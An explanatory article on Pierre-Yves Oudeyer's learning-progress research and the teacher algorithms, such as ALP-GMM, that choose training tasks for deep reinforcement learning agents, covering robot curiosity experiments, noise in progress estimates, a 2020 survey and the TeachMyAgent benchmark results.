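# Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and automatic curriculum learning with teacher algorithms

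## Learning progress, from curious robots to deep reinforcement learning

Pierre-Yves Oudeyer (born 1977) is a French artificial intelligence researcher and a research director at Inria, France's national research institute for computer science. He leads its Flowers team, which he joined after eight years at Sony's Computer Science Laboratory in Paris. He works in developmental robotics, the field of building machines that learn somewhat as young children do, over a long time and without an engineer setting every exercise. Much of his work is based on the idea that a learner should practise where its performance is changing fastest. With Rémy Portelas, Cédric Colas and others, he has used this idea to develop teacher algorithms, which are programs that choose what another learning program trains on next.

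### Choosing what to practise

That other program is usually a deep reinforcement learning (deep RL) agent, a neural network that learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. One example is a simulated two-legged walker on a track with obstacles. At each step, the network receives readings about the walker's body and the ground ahead, then sends commands to the walker's motors. The walker earns reward for moving forward and loses a little for motor effort. The attempt ends if its head hits an obstacle. *Teacher algorithms for curriculum learning of Deep RL in continuously parameterized environments* (Portelas, Colas and colleagues, 2019) used a version in which the walker also loses 100 points when this happens.

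A track with obstacles of one height is a task, and the full range of heights is the task space. The walker is the student. The teacher algorithm picks a height, receives the total reward from the attempt, and picks again. It has no access to the network's inner workings, so it bases each choice only on past tasks and their results.

Suppose the teacher can choose the heights for 10,000 attempts, and the aim is for the walker to do well at the end on average over all heights. Portelas and colleagues call this the strategic student problem, a name from developmental robotics. Let c(p) be the student's current competence on task p, measured by reward or success rate. The teacher's goal is to make the sum of c(p) over the whole task space as large as possible after the last attempt. For a continuous range of heights, the sum becomes an integral.

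The simplest teacher picks every height equally often. Say there are ten heights, of which the walker already clears three and five are too high for its short legs ever to clear. Then eight attempts in ten go to heights where competence has almost no room to rise. Some practice on the mastered heights helps the walker keep its skill, but three tenths of all attempts is more than it needs. A human expert could instead write a schedule from low to high, but would have to know in advance what is hard for this walker and when to move on, and would have to write a new one for a walker with different legs.

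The teacher cannot measure final competence before the end, so it needs a surrogate objective, a quantity that it can measure now and maximise in its place. Oudeyer's candidate is learning progress (LP), the change in competence on a task over a stretch of training. Some invented numbers for the walker:

| Obstacles | Success after 1,000 attempts | After 2,000 | After 3,000 | LP over the last 1,000 |
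|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (mastered) | 96% | 97% | 97% | 0 |
| Medium (improving) | 10% | 25% | 45% | +20 points |
| Very high (impossible) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

If the teacher chose the obstacles with the lowest success rate, it would spend the rest of the run on impossible ones, and if it chose those with the highest, it would stay with the low ones. LP is zero in both cases, because the student cannot learn the impossible obstacles and has already mastered the low ones, and the teacher does not have to distinguish the two cases.

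In a fourth curve, for low obstacles set close together, the walker's success rate goes from 90% to 92% to 62%. A neural network can lose an old skill this way because training on one task alters weights that another task relies on, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. LP here is −30 points, so a teacher that maximises signed LP would rank this task last, behind the impossible one. Absolute learning progress (ALP) is the size of the change, regardless of sign. The forgotten task has an ALP of 30 points and ranks first, and it is probably the task that needs practice most urgently.

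Taking the absolute value makes ALP more sensitive to noise, because random rises and falls in the measured success rate no longer cancel out over time. A teacher using ALP therefore needs enough attempts behind each estimate to tell real change from noise.

### Robots rewarded for progress

Learning progress (LP) began as a theory of curiosity. Psychologists such as Daniel Berlyne had proposed that people find situations of intermediate novelty the most rewarding, but they didn't say how a machine might compute "intermediate". In 1991, Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested rewarding a program for its own improvement. In *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) designed a version to work on a physical robot, which they called Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity (IAC).

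A robot running IAC learns to predict what its sensors will register after each action, and it is rewarded when its prediction error falls. Oudeyer and colleagues point out that a robot that instead seeks out whatever it predicts worst may run into a wall over and over, since it can never quite predict the bounce. Rewarding a fall in error gets the robot away from the wall, where the error stays high. The fall has to be measured within the same kind of activity, because a robot that switches from something hard to something easy lowers its error without learning anything. IAC therefore splits the space of situations and actions into regions, gives each region its own predictor and list of past errors, and computes progress inside each region from smoothed averages. Most of the time, the robot takes the action with the highest expected progress.

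In a simulated test, the robot could emit sounds in three frequency ranges. The effects of one range were easy to predict, those of another were impossible to learn, and those of the third were learnable but harder to predict. Over 100 repetitions, a robot using IAC learned the third range about 2.6 times as fast as one acting at random, and ended with a lower error. It was slower at the start because it spent its early actions on the easy range.

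The better-known experiment put a Sony AIBO robot dog on a baby's play mat, with one toy it could bite and another it could bash. In the run the paper describes in detail, the robot first mostly turned its head, then bit in all directions, then bashed in all directions. Later it bit the toy that could be bitten, and finally it bashed the one that could be bashed. Nobody had programmed this order, and details varied between runs. Because each run took hours, the team built a simulation from recorded data and used it for 200 more runs to study the regularities.

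IAC split its space into regions without using learning progress. *R-IAC* (Baranes and Oudeyer, 2009) instead tries possible cuts through a region and keeps the one that makes learning progress differ most between the two halves. It also samples regions with a probability that depends on their progress, whereas IAC chose the region with the most progress. R-IAC learned far better than IAC in a space where only a small part was neither trivial nor unlearnable.

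Both methods still measured progress in prediction, and a robot can become very good at predicting without becoming able to do much. Baranes and Oudeyer (2013), in *Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots*, give the example of a robot that learns ten ways to push a ball forward when learning to push it in ten directions would be more useful. Their remedy, SAGG-RIAC, has the robot set its own goals and track its competence at reaching them. Each region of the task space gets an interest score. The program takes the most recent attempts in the region, sums competence over the older half and over the newer half, and divides the absolute difference between the sums by the number of attempts. This score is essentially ALP, and it uses the absolute value for the same reason: if part of the body breaks, competence falls in regions the robot had mastered,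 and the robot should return to them. About 70% of goals come from regions chosen in proportion to interest, 20% from anywhere in the task space, and the rest from near the worst failures in interesting regions.

Baranes and Oudeyer tried this on an arm with many redundant joints, a four-legged walker and an arm controlling a fishing rod with a flexible line. Choosing goals by competence progress worked better than choosing them at random, and the difference was statistically significant. The robots also learned which parts of the task space they could not reach.

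Forestier, Mollard and Oudeyer (2017), in *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning*, applied the approach to a real humanoid robot (a journal version appeared in 2022). The robot's arm could reach two joysticks. One joystick did nothing, and the other steered a smaller robot that could hit a ball, which set off lights and sounds. Eight other objects were distractors that the arm could not affect, and two of these moved at random. The robot was given no target. It used LP to choose among several kinds of goal, such as moving its hand, a joystick or the ball, and progressed to nested tool use, in which it moved the joystick to make the smaller robot move the ball. Forestier and colleagues also found that practising several kinds of goal could teach the complex skills more efficiently than practising those skills alone. This matters for teacher algorithms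 because time spent on easier tasks can help with harder ones.

### The move to deep RL

These robots mostly stored what they had tried and looked up the nearest useful example when they needed it, so they forgot little. In 2007 Oudeyer and colleagues had also chosen one predictor per region over a single large one to avoid forgetting. Deep RL usually trains one network on everything, which makes forgetting a problem again. Using the absolute value of learning progress therefore matters much more, because it is also high when performance on a task is falling.

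*Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning* (Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues, 2017), one of the first tests of LP with deep RL, came from outside Oudeyer's group. It took the idea from his earlier work with Frédéric Kaplan and applied it to a fixed list of tasks. The teacher's reward is the change in the student's score since the student last practised the same task. The changes on one task add up to the final score minus the first, because the intermediate scores cancel. A teacher that maximises total progress over the whole run therefore maximises the sum of final scores, which is very nearly the strategic student's aim.

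The cancelling argument applies to signed progress over a whole run, but a teacher has to choose tasks during the run, from noisy scores. Matiisen and colleagues treated this choice as a multi-armed bandit, the problem of choosing repeatedly among options while learning their values from the results. In one variant, the teacher fits a straight line to the recent scores on each task and favours tasks where the line is steep in either direction. The case for ALP has to rest on experiments, because the cancelling argument does not apply to absolute values: a score that rose and fell forever would keep earning reward.

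They ran two experiments. In the first, which used ordinary supervised learning, a network learned to add numbers of up to nine digits, and the teacher chose the lengths. This worked better than both uniform practice and the best hand-written schedule, and using the absolute value improved almost every variant. When the teacher chose the length of each number separately, the advantage mostly disappeared. Uniform practice was competitive, and the hand-written schedule was hard to beat. The second experiment used deep RL in mazes built in the video game *Minecraft*, with five tasks ranging from a single room to four rooms separated by walls and lava. An agent that trained only on the last maze made no progress, and uniform practice over all five was slow. The teacher did about as well as a hand-tuned schedule. Each result averages only three runs, so small differences mean little, but the difference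 between learning with the easier mazes and failing to learn without them is large.

Colas, Fournier and colleagues (2018), in *CURIOUS*, brought the Flowers team's own line into deep RL. Their student is a simulated robot arm at a table with two cubes, and it acts as its own teacher, choosing among four kinds of goal: reach a point with the gripper, push a cube to a spot, pick a cube up and place it, or stack one cube on the other. A single network handles all four. In about a tenth of its episodes the agent tests itself without the random variation it normally adds for exploration, and it records success or failure. Competence on a kind of goal is the success rate over the latest batch of tests, and LP is that rate minus the rate for the batch before. With N kinds of goal, the probability of practising kind i is

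p(i) = ε/N + (1 − ε) × |LP(i)| / (sum of |LP| over all kinds)

where ε is the share of choices left to chance. Applied to the walker's four curves with ε at 0.2, the rule would give the forgotten task 53% of practice, the improving one 37%, and the mastered and impossible ones 5% each. The 5% is there so that the agent notices if an "impossible" task becomes learnable. CURIOUS applies the same probabilities a second time, when it selects which stored experience to train the network on.

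Colas and colleagues plot one run in which the arm learned to reach, then push, then pick and place, then stack. At around episode 80,000, its success at picking and placing dropped for no visible reason. ALP for that kind of goal went up, and so did practice on it. Because this was only one run, they also caused a failure on purpose. Partway through training, they shifted the arm's perception of one cube, which ruined its pushing of that cube, and compared CURIOUS with an identical agent that chose kinds of goal at random. Over ten trials, CURIOUS needed 43,000 episodes to get back to 95% of its earlier performance, about 45% fewer than the 78,000 the random agent needed. In another test, they added up to seven impossible kinds of goal, which involved pushing cubes that were out of reach. CURIOUS's lead over random choice grew as they added more.

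However, the LP measure responds slowly because it averages over past tests. The agent keeps practising something for a while after mastering it, and is late to start on something new that has become learnable. CURIOUS also picks targets uniformly within each kind of goal, so it uses LP only to choose among a few kinds that the researchers defined by hand.

By 2019, deep RL agents had used LP to choose from short lists, either of goals in one unchanging world or of a few separate mazes. The robotics methods could divide up a continuous space, but nobody had tried them as teachers for a deep RL agent whose surroundings changed from one attempt to the next. POET, a system that Rui Wang and colleagues published that year, produced walkers for a continuous range of obstacle courses by evolving a population in which each walker specialised in a single course. Portelas and colleagues instead wanted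 a single network that would never meet exactly the same track twice and would become competent over as much of the space as the walker's body allowed. The teacher would have no prior information about which tracks were easy or whether most of them were impossible, and with infinitely many possible tracks it could not keep a separate score for each. Their new teacher, ALP-GMM, therefore estimates ALP across the whole space from scattered single attempts.

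## The ALP-GMM teacher and its experiments

For ALP-GMM, a task is a short list of numbers. On the tracks that Portelas and colleagues call Stump Tracks, these are the average height of the obstacles, from 0 to 3, and the spacing between them, from 0 to 6. The teacher picks a pair of values p, and a generator builds a track from it with some randomness, so the same p gives a slightly different track each time. The walker makes one attempt, and the teacher receives only the total reward r.

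Write c_T(p) for the walker's competence on task p after the last attempt, T. The teacher's aim is to

maximise ∫ c_T(p) dp over the whole task space.

This is the same aim as the strategic student's, with equal weight on every track the generator can build. The integral includes impossible tracks, but they add almost nothing to it whatever the teacher does.

Since the teacher practically never picks the same pair twice, ALP-GMM compares each reward with the one from the most similar earlier task.

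### How the teacher chooses a track

GMM stands for Gaussian mixture model, a standard way to describe a scatter of points as several overlapping bell-shaped clouds, each with its own centre, width and tilt. The teacher works like this:

1. For the first 250 attempts, it picks tracks at random.
2. After each attempt, it searches the full history for the earlier pair closest to the new one and records ALP = |r_new − r_nearest|.
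3. Every 250 attempts, it takes the latest 250 points, each made up of a height, a spacing and an ALP. It fits mixtures of 2 to 10 Gaussians to them and keeps the one that does best on Akaike's information criterion, which favours a close fit but subtracts a penalty for every adjustable number.
4. For each new track, it picks at random with probability 20%. Otherwise it selects a Gaussian with probability proportional to that Gaussian's mean ALP, and draws a height and a spacing from it.

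On Stump Tracks, each Gaussian has ten adjustable numbers (three for the centre, six for the shape and one for the weight). Another Gaussian is therefore worth adding only if it raises the log-likelihood, the measure of fit, by more than ten.

Suppose the fit gives three Gaussians. One covers medium obstacles, where the walker is improving, and has a mean ALP of 60. Another covers low obstacles set close together, which the walker is starting to forget, and has a mean of 30. The third covers very high obstacles and has a mean of 10, because the distance the walker gets varies a little even when it has no chance of succeeding. The means add up to 100 and the Gaussians share 80% of the tracks, so they receive 48%, 24% and 8%. Of the next 250 tracks, about 120 have medium obstacles, 60 have low ones, 20 have very high ones, and 50 are drawn at random from the whole range. If the walker then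 masters the medium obstacles and their mean ALP falls to 10, the shares become 16%, 48% and 16%, so the walker gets the most practice on the low obstacles it is starting to forget.

The full history helps the teacher detect forgetting. If the walker earned 280 points on an easy track early in training, has not tried a similar track for 5,000 attempts, and now earns 150 when the teacher randomly picks one, the ALP is immediately 130. A teacher that compares only recent attempts would miss this drop unless it happened within its window. But ALP-GMM neither controls nor corrects for the time between the two attempts it compares, so a rise of 30 points over the last 200 attempts counts the same as a rise of 30 since the start of training.

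Portelas and colleagues also adapted two older methods from the Flowers team for comparison. One is RIAC, the region-splitting method from robotics. Its regions can only get smaller, whereas ALP-GMM fits new clouds every 250 attempts.

The other method, Covar-GMM, comes from research on how babies learn to make sounds. In *Self-organization of early vocal development in infants and machines*, Moulin-Frier, Nguyen and Oudeyer (2014) had a simulated learner choose which sounds to practise with its vocal tract. They fitted Gaussians to points made up of a time, a goal and a competence, and weighted each Gaussian by the covariance between time and competence, which is positive where competence has been rising. Gaussians with a negative covariance got almost no weight, so the method largely ignores forgetting.

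### Results on the tracks

The students were simulated walkers, each with one of three bodies: the default two-legged one, one with short legs, or one with four legs. After training, Portelas and colleagues counted how many test tracks from across the task space each walker had mastered, which meant earning more than 230 points. Some of these tracks are impossible, so even a perfect walker would score below 100%. Most conditions had 32 separate runs.

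The short-legged walker can manage few tracks. It did best with a hand-made curriculum, mastering more than 20% of the test tracks, compared with 14.9% under ALP-GMM, 10.6% under Covar-GMM and 8.6% under RIAC. On a test of 50 tracks, ALP-GMM's lead over Covar-GMM was about two tracks. The default walker mastered 39.6% under ALP-GMM and 18.2% under a teacher that picked tracks at random. For the four-legged walker, random tracks were good enough, presumably because it can handle most tracks and random choice wastes little. How much a teacher helps therefore depends a lot on how much of the task space the student can learn.

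The hand-made curriculum draws tracks from a small window in the task space. The window starts over the easiest tracks and moves towards harder ones when the walker's average reward is high enough, but it never moves back. Once it has moved on to high obstacles, the walker gets no more practice on low ones and can forget them. This forgetting lowers the score on the final test, which covers the whole space. ALP-GMM protects against it because a fifth of its tracks come from anywhere in the space and because a fall in reward raises ALP.

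In a harder setting, Hexagon Tracks, the obstacles are hexagons and 12 numbers control their shape. ALP-GMM mastered 80% of the test tracks there, compared with 68% for the hand-made curriculum. ALP-GMM's result is a little surprising, because even the nearest earlier track is far away in 12 dimensions. If 10,000 earlier tracks formed an even grid, neighbours would be 1% of the range apart along each axis in two dimensions and 46% apart in twelve. The teacher is therefore comparing rewards on quite different tracks. It also fits Gaussians with 105 adjustable numbers each to only 250 points. Perhaps the method works with only a rough idea of which part of the space is changing, at least when most of the space is learnable.

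The team that designed ALP-GMM ran all these comparisons on tracks it had also designed. Romac, Portelas and colleagues later compared ALP-GMM with a wider range of teachers on a shared benchmark in *TeachMyAgent*.

### Robustness and the toy spaces

Portelas and colleagues also tested ALP-GMM with a larger share of impossible tracks. Its score with the default walker fell from 39.6% to 34.3%. The p-value for this drop was high, which they took as a sign of robustness. But a high p-value only means that a difference at least this large would not be unusual if the extra impossible tracks had no effect. It doesn't rule out that they lowered the score.

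*How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018), published a year earlier and sharing two authors with this paper, warns that a test may find no significant difference because noisy runs hide a real one. That could easily happen here. If final scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 10 points, then with 32 runs per condition the standard error of the difference would be 2.5 points, and a true drop of 5.3 points would be significant only a little more than half the time. The best estimate is still that ALP-GMM lost about 13% of its score. The results do support the weaker claim that, even with the extra impossible tracks, ALP-GMM did far better than random choice had done without them.

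The number of runs is a strength of the paper. In an example from the same guide, a comparison of two algorithms that perform equally well gave a p-value of 0.031 with five runs each. ALP-GMM's 21-point lead over random choice on the default walker, over 32 runs, is much harder to attribute to chance.

The team also built artificial task spaces with no walker, and Covar-GMM did better than ALP-GMM in most versions. The space is divided into cubes, with only one corner unlocked at the start. Each attempt in an unlocked cube raises the reward for the next attempt there, up to 100, and a cube unlocks when a neighbouring cube's reward passes 75.

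There are two likely reasons. First, reward in these spaces never falls, so ALP-GMM has no forgetting to detect. Second, the nearest earlier attempt can lie on the other side of a border. If one cube gives a reward of 70 and the locked cube next to it gives 0, an attempt in the locked cube can produce an ALP of 70, although reward there cannot rise yet. Covar-GMM is less exposed to this because it favors areas where reward rises with time, and a fixed difference between two cubes does not depend on time. On Stump Tracks, something similar could happen around the height at which obstacles become impossible.

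### What noise does to the estimate

A bigger problem for ALP-GMM is random variation in reward. Suppose a task gives a reward of 0 or 100 with equal probability, and the student never improves at it. Two attempts differ by 100 half of the time and by 0 the other half, so the mean ALP is 50. A task with no noise, on which the student improves by 20 points between attempts, has an ALP of 20, so ALP-GMM would give the random task two and a half times as much practice. Collecting more attempts does not help, because the teacher takes the absolute value of each difference before averaging.

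More generally, if a student succeeds with a fixed probability q and success is worth 100 points, the mean ALP is 100 × 2q(1 − q). This is zero for tasks that the student always or never solves, and highest for tasks it solves half of the time. With all-or-nothing rewards, then, ALP-GMM mostly favours tasks of intermediate difficulty, which is a different surrogate objective from learning progress. Real progress has little effect on the mean ALP, which is 52 if the success rate rises from 40% to 60% between two attempts and 50 if it stays at 50%.

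The walker's rewards are partly like this, since its tracks are random and it loses 100 points for falling. This may not matter much, because tracks that the walker sometimes manages are often ones it is about to learn. Episode rewards have also been good enough for at least one real robot. *Scaling Rough Terrain Locomotion with Automatic Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a curriculum that computes learning progress from them. The resulting policy let ANYmal-D, a four-legged robot, move at 2.5 metres per second over stairs, slopes and gravel.

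Noise does more harm when luck limits how often the agent can succeed. Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues (2021) give an example from *Minecraft* in *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain*. An agent can collect jungle planks only if it starts in a jungle, so if that happens 20% of the time, its success rate cannot exceed 20%. By the formula above, ALP-GMM's estimate for this task would stay at 32 however well the agent had learned it.

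Kanitscheider and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, also derived how large the error is when a teacher estimates the slope of a learning curve from two measurements. If each measurement averages n attempts and the two are a time Δt apart, the expected squared error is approximately

2σ² / (n Δt²) + (μ″)² Δt² / 4

where σ² is the variance of a single result and μ″ is the curvature of the true learning curve. The first term is noise. It grows quickly when the measurements are close together, and the teacher then ends up measuring "the slope of the noise". The second term is the error from using an out-of-date comparison, and it grows as the measurements move apart. The best gap is (8σ² / (n (μ″)²))^(1/4), so a teacher needs 16 times as many attempts to halve it. In these terms, ALP-GMM has n = 1 and leaves the gap to chance.

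Kanitscheider and colleagues' own solution keeps two running averages of the success rate for each task. One follows recent results, and the other is a smoothed version of the first that lags behind it. Learning progress is the difference between the two. For the coin toss, both averages stay near 50% and the difference stays small. But the method requires a list of separate, labelled tasks that the student attempts many times, which a continuous space does not provide. The researchers left the grouping of similar tasks for future work.

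Scheler, Niehues and Klink (2023), in *Self-Paced Absolute Learning Progress as a Regularized Approach to Curriculum Learning*, did change how ALP-GMM computes ALP, but for a different reason. They argue that when reward on a task goes from very low to low, the student is probably just reusing old skills, and that a rise at the top of the range is more likely to be new learning. Their method, self-paced ALP, rescales rewards to between −1 and 0 and then applies

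f(x) = −α(1 − e^(x/α))

before taking the difference. This squeezes low rewards together. With α at 0.5, a rise from −1 to −0.8 gives an ALP of 0.03, and a rise from −0.2 to 0 gives 0.16. A coin toss between −1 and 0 gives 0.22 on average, which is still more than either. A smaller α can put the rise at the top ahead of the coin toss, but the method still compares one attempt with one neighbour, so it does not average out the noise.

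The experiments with self-paced ALP are also small. On the walker, it reached roughly ALP-GMM's final level sooner, but with only three runs against ALP-GMM's ten. The two were about equal in a task where a robot catches a ball. Self-paced ALP clearly beat ALP-GMM only in the toy space. In one three-dimensional version, it mastered 65% of the cubes and ALP-GMM 48%, though Scheler and colleagues picked self-paced ALP's best setting separately for each version. In another, where a newly opened cube starts at the average reward of its neighbours, random choice mastered 99.8% and ALP-GMM 92.8%. A teacher may add little when practice on one task carries over so easily to the next.

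Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026), in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, list the usual ways to reduce noise in learning-progress estimates, including moving averages and fitting a slope to a window of recent results. One of the teachers that Matiisen and colleagues tested in 2017 repeated each task several times before estimating its slope. ALP-GMM could also reduce noise by comparing groups of neighbours. If it averaged 25 older attempts and 25 newer ones before taking the difference, the coin toss's ALP would drop from 50 to about 11, well below the improving task's 20. RIAC already averages this way inside its regions. But the teacher would need about 50 attempts in one part of the space for each estimate, and it has only 250 recent points to divide among as many as ten Gaussians. *Curriculum reinforcement learning with measurable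 task representation learning* (2026), which uses ALP-GMM as a comparison method, still computes ALP from a single nearest neighbour.

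## The 2020 survey and the benchmark that followed

By 2020, dozens of methods adapted what a deep RL agent trains on, but researchers described them in different terms, such as curiosity, self-play and domain randomisation. The ALP-GMM team and Lilian Weng of OpenAI gave these methods a common name and classification in a short survey, *Automatic Curriculum Learning For Deep RL* (Portelas, Colas and colleagues, 2020).

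### What counts as an automatic curriculum

The 2020 survey defines automatic curriculum learning (ACL) as a family of mechanisms that adapt the distribution of an agent's training data by "learning to adjust the selection of learning situations" to the agent's abilities. An ACL method learns a function that takes the training history and returns the next task. Its aim generalizes that of the strategic student. The target tasks can cover the whole task space, as in ALP-GMM, or be a single hard task, and performance on them can be measured by reward or by an exploration score.

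Portelas and colleagues do not count curricula that emerge as a by-product of training as automatic curriculum learning. Their example is on-policy training, in which an agent learns only from data that its current behaviour produces. As a walker improves, it gets further along the track, so its data include more of the far end, but no mechanism selected that change. They do include self-play, where an agent trains against present or past versions of itself, because each opponent is in effect a different task.

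The definition does not seem to draw a clear line here. According to the survey, some self-play agents, including the Go program AlphaGo Zero, always face copies of themselves. Nothing selects the opponent in that case, and it gets harder because the agent has learned, which is also why the on-policy walker's data change. AlphaStar, which plays the video game *StarCraft II*, fits the definition much better, since it keeps a league of current and past opponents and picks challenging ones by their win rates. A stricter reading of "learning to adjust" would require a mechanism that records results and uses them to change its choices. ALP-GMM and AlphaStar would meet that requirement, but AlphaGo Zero would not.

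In *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, Narvekar, Peng and colleagues (2020) describe self-play as an implicit curriculum. Their survey is much longer than the one by Portelas and colleagues and has a wider scope. It covers how to create intermediate tasks, order them and transfer knowledge between them, and it includes curricula made by people. It sorts the work along seven dimensions, whereas Portelas and colleagues use three questions.

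### Why, what and how

The first of these is why anyone would use a curriculum. It can speed up learning on a single task, for example by replaying the most informative experiences more often. It can make a hard task solvable, for example by starting a robot close to its goal and then moving the start further away. It can train a generalist to cope with new tracks, as in ALP-GMM, or an arm to reach many goals, as in CURIOUS. When nobody knows in advance which goals are possible, it can organise open-ended exploration, for instance by rewarding an agent for skills that differ from one another.

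Methods also differ in what they control. Most act while the agent collects data. They can change the starting position, as in the robot example, or the reward, for example by requiring more precision in a reaching task as the arm improves. CURIOUS selects goals, the *Minecraft* teacher of Matiisen and colleagues selected environments, and AlphaStar selects opponents. Some methods act on the replay memory, a store of past experiences that many agents train on. They select which experiences to use, as CURIOUS also does, or alter them.

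Finally, methods differ in the surrogate objective they optimise. Besides LP, the survey lists reward, intermediate difficulty, diversity, surprise, energy (replaying attempts in which objects moved a lot) and success against an adversary, which is the objective of self-play.

In the survey's scheme, ALP-GMM aims at generalisation, controls environments and optimises LP. OpenAI's automatic domain randomisation (ADR) has the same aim and also controls environments. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) used ADR to train a robot hand's controller only in simulation, then used the controller on a real robot. ADR starts from one simulated environment and gives each of its properties a range of values. Some of the time, it sets one property to the edge of its range and records how well the agent does. It widens the range if the agent does well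 and narrows it if the agent does badly. The agent therefore keeps meeting conditions that it can only just handle, and Portelas and colleagues list ADR's surrogate objective as intermediate difficulty.

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) introduced a method that changes the goals attached to stored experience. If a robot arm tries to push a cube to one spot and the cube stops at another, the method relabels the attempt as if the second spot had been the goal, so the arm gets a reward it can learn from. In the survey's terms, the purpose is to train a multi-goal agent, the method controls stored experience, and it optimises reward. The paper describes the result as "a form of implicit curriculum", because the substituted goals get harder as the agent improves. Portelas and colleagues include the method because the substitution deliberately raises the share of rewarded experience. But the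 substitution rule stays the same throughout training, so the method would not qualify under the stricter reading above.

### Four surrogate objectives in hard cases

Intermediate difficulty and learning progress often favour the same tasks, and Portelas and colleagues introduce intermediate difficulty as an intuitive way to maximise learning progress. Unlike learning progress, intermediate difficulty needs a threshold. GoalGAN, a teacher that generates tasks with a neural network, counts a task as intermediate if the student succeeds between 25% and 75% of the time. Surprise is usually the error of a model that predicts what will happen next, and diversity favours whatever the student has rarely encountered.

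The differences matter most in awkward cases. The table assumes that the teacher measures ALP exactly, and uses GoalGAN's thresholds.

| Case | Intermediate difficulty | ALP | Surprise | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success stuck at 50% | Always high | Zero | High if the outcome is unpredictable | Falls with practice |
| Pure noise, such as a screen of static | Zero, unless chance counts as success | Zero | Always high | Always high if each picture counts as new |
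| Skill being forgotten, from 90% to 60% | High only below 75% | High from the first drop | High if the student still expects success | Low |
| Never yet solved | Zero | Zero | High if unfamiliar | High until tried often |

ALP has a clear advantage in the first two rows, where practice achieves nothing, although ALP-GMM loses part of it because its estimates are noisy. Surprise can also avoid the screen of static if it is measured as the disagreement among several models instead of their error, since all the models eventually predict the same average picture. When a skill is being forgotten, ALP rises before the success rate has fallen into the intermediate range. ALP returns to zero if the skill disappears completely and performance stays flat, so the teacher must either react during the fall or compare new results with much older ones.

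In the last row, ALP gives no guidance because it is zero both for an impossible task and for one that the student would begin to master after another hour of practice. The teacher needs another way to select the task, such as favoring diversity or making a share of its choices at random. It can also rely on easier tasks whose skills carry over. Partial rewards help too. The walker earns reward for distance, so its ALP can rise before it has mastered any track. If it earned reward only for finishing, ALP would stay at zero until the first success.

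Portelas and colleagues cite a 2012 result by Manuel Lopes and Oudeyer that maximising learning progress (LP) is optimal when learning curves are concave, meaning that each hour of practice brings less than the one before. On such a curve, a flat stretch means there is little left to gain. But if a skill takes a long time to get started, its curve is flat before it is steep, and a teacher that follows LP alone may stop assigning it too early.

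### What the field lacked

Portelas and colleagues criticized the lack of comparative studies and standard benchmarks, and wrote that a theoretical understanding of ACL was still missing. They also pointed out ideas that deep RL researchers had not tried, such as using LP to choose opponents in self-play, or changing the agent's body, senses or memory as it learns.

More broadly, they hoped that curricula would lead to open-ended learners. They quoted Alan Turing's suggestion of simulating a child's mind instead of an adult's, and imagined an agent that starts out simple and learns to reach a great many goals, with ACL guiding both its tasks and the growth of its abilities. They had no experiment to support this, and only a few of the systems they classified were designed mainly for open-ended exploration.

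### TeachMyAgent

The group's answer to the missing benchmark came in 2021. Romac and colleagues compared seven teachers with random choice, using the same students and test tracks for each. Five experiments used variants of Stump Tracks:

- In the mostly impossible version, obstacles could be up to three times as high as before, so that almost 80% of tracks were impossible.
- In the mostly trivial version, half of the task space had practically no obstacles.
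- In the forgetting test, the researchers erased the student's network and stored experience twice during training.
- In the rugged version, they cut up the task space and shuffled the pieces, so that easy tracks lay among impossible ones.
- In the last experiment, they varied the student's body and its learning algorithm.

The forgetting test is a crude one, because a real network usually loses some skills and keeps others.

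The three LP teachers, ALP-GMM, Covar-GMM and RIAC, need no expert knowledge. GoalGAN and Setter-Solver, which generates tasks over the whole range of predicted difficulty, need a reward threshold that defines mastery. ADR needs this threshold and an easy task to start from. SPDL (self-paced deep RL) needs an initial region of the task space and a target region to move towards. Romac and colleagues ran each experiment with three levels of expert knowledge: none, only the mastery threshold, and everything the teachers could use. When ADR or SPDL was given no easy starting point, it started from a random one.

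A separate environment, Parkour, combined most of the difficulties. Six numbers defined each track: three for the shape of the ground and ceiling, two for the placement of objects to climb on, and one for the water level. The student was a two-legged walker, a fish or a chimpanzee-like climber. The teacher received only the mastery threshold, not the type of student.

These are the percentages of test tracks mastered after 20 million training steps, averaged over 32 runs on Stump Tracks and 48 on Parkour:

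| Teacher | Mostly impossible, threshold only | Mostly impossible, full knowledge | Forgetting, full knowledge | Rugged, full knowledge | Parkour, threshold only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALP-GMM | 43.5 | 48.4 | 43.0 | 42.5 | 26.4 |
| Covar-GMM | 31.2 | 38.2 | 39.5 | 41.3 | 22.1 |
| RIAC | 20.5 | 25.2 | 37.7 | 37.7 | 23.0 |
| GoalGAN | 12.7 | 39.7 | 23.4 | 41.2 | 20.3 |
| Setter-Solver | 25.3 | 28.2 | 37.4 | 34.7 | 11.3 |
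| ADR | 7.8 | 45.3 | 39.8 | 17.0 | 6.7 |
| SPDL | 6.7 | 19.1 | 12.9 | 31.0 | 13.5 |
| Random | 18.0 | 18.0 | 27.8 | 30.3 | 16.9 |

ALP-GMM had the highest score in every column. With full knowledge, GoalGAN did slightly better in the mostly trivial space (45.6% against 44.3%), and Covar-GMM did better with varied students (32.6% against 29.8%).

The effect of expert knowledge is more informative than the ranking. On mostly impossible tracks, an easy starting point raised ADR's score from 7.8% to 45.3%. ALP-GMM still led by three points, but that is only about 1.3 standard errors, estimated from the spread of the runs, so the two methods may well be equally good there. ALP-GMM's main advantage is that it does well when no expert can provide a starting point.

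ADR is also weak in the rugged space because it stops widening a range when the edge is too hard, even if there are easy tracks beyond it. GoalGAN did badly with students that forgot because it kept a store of suitably difficult tasks, which became far too difficult after a student was reset.

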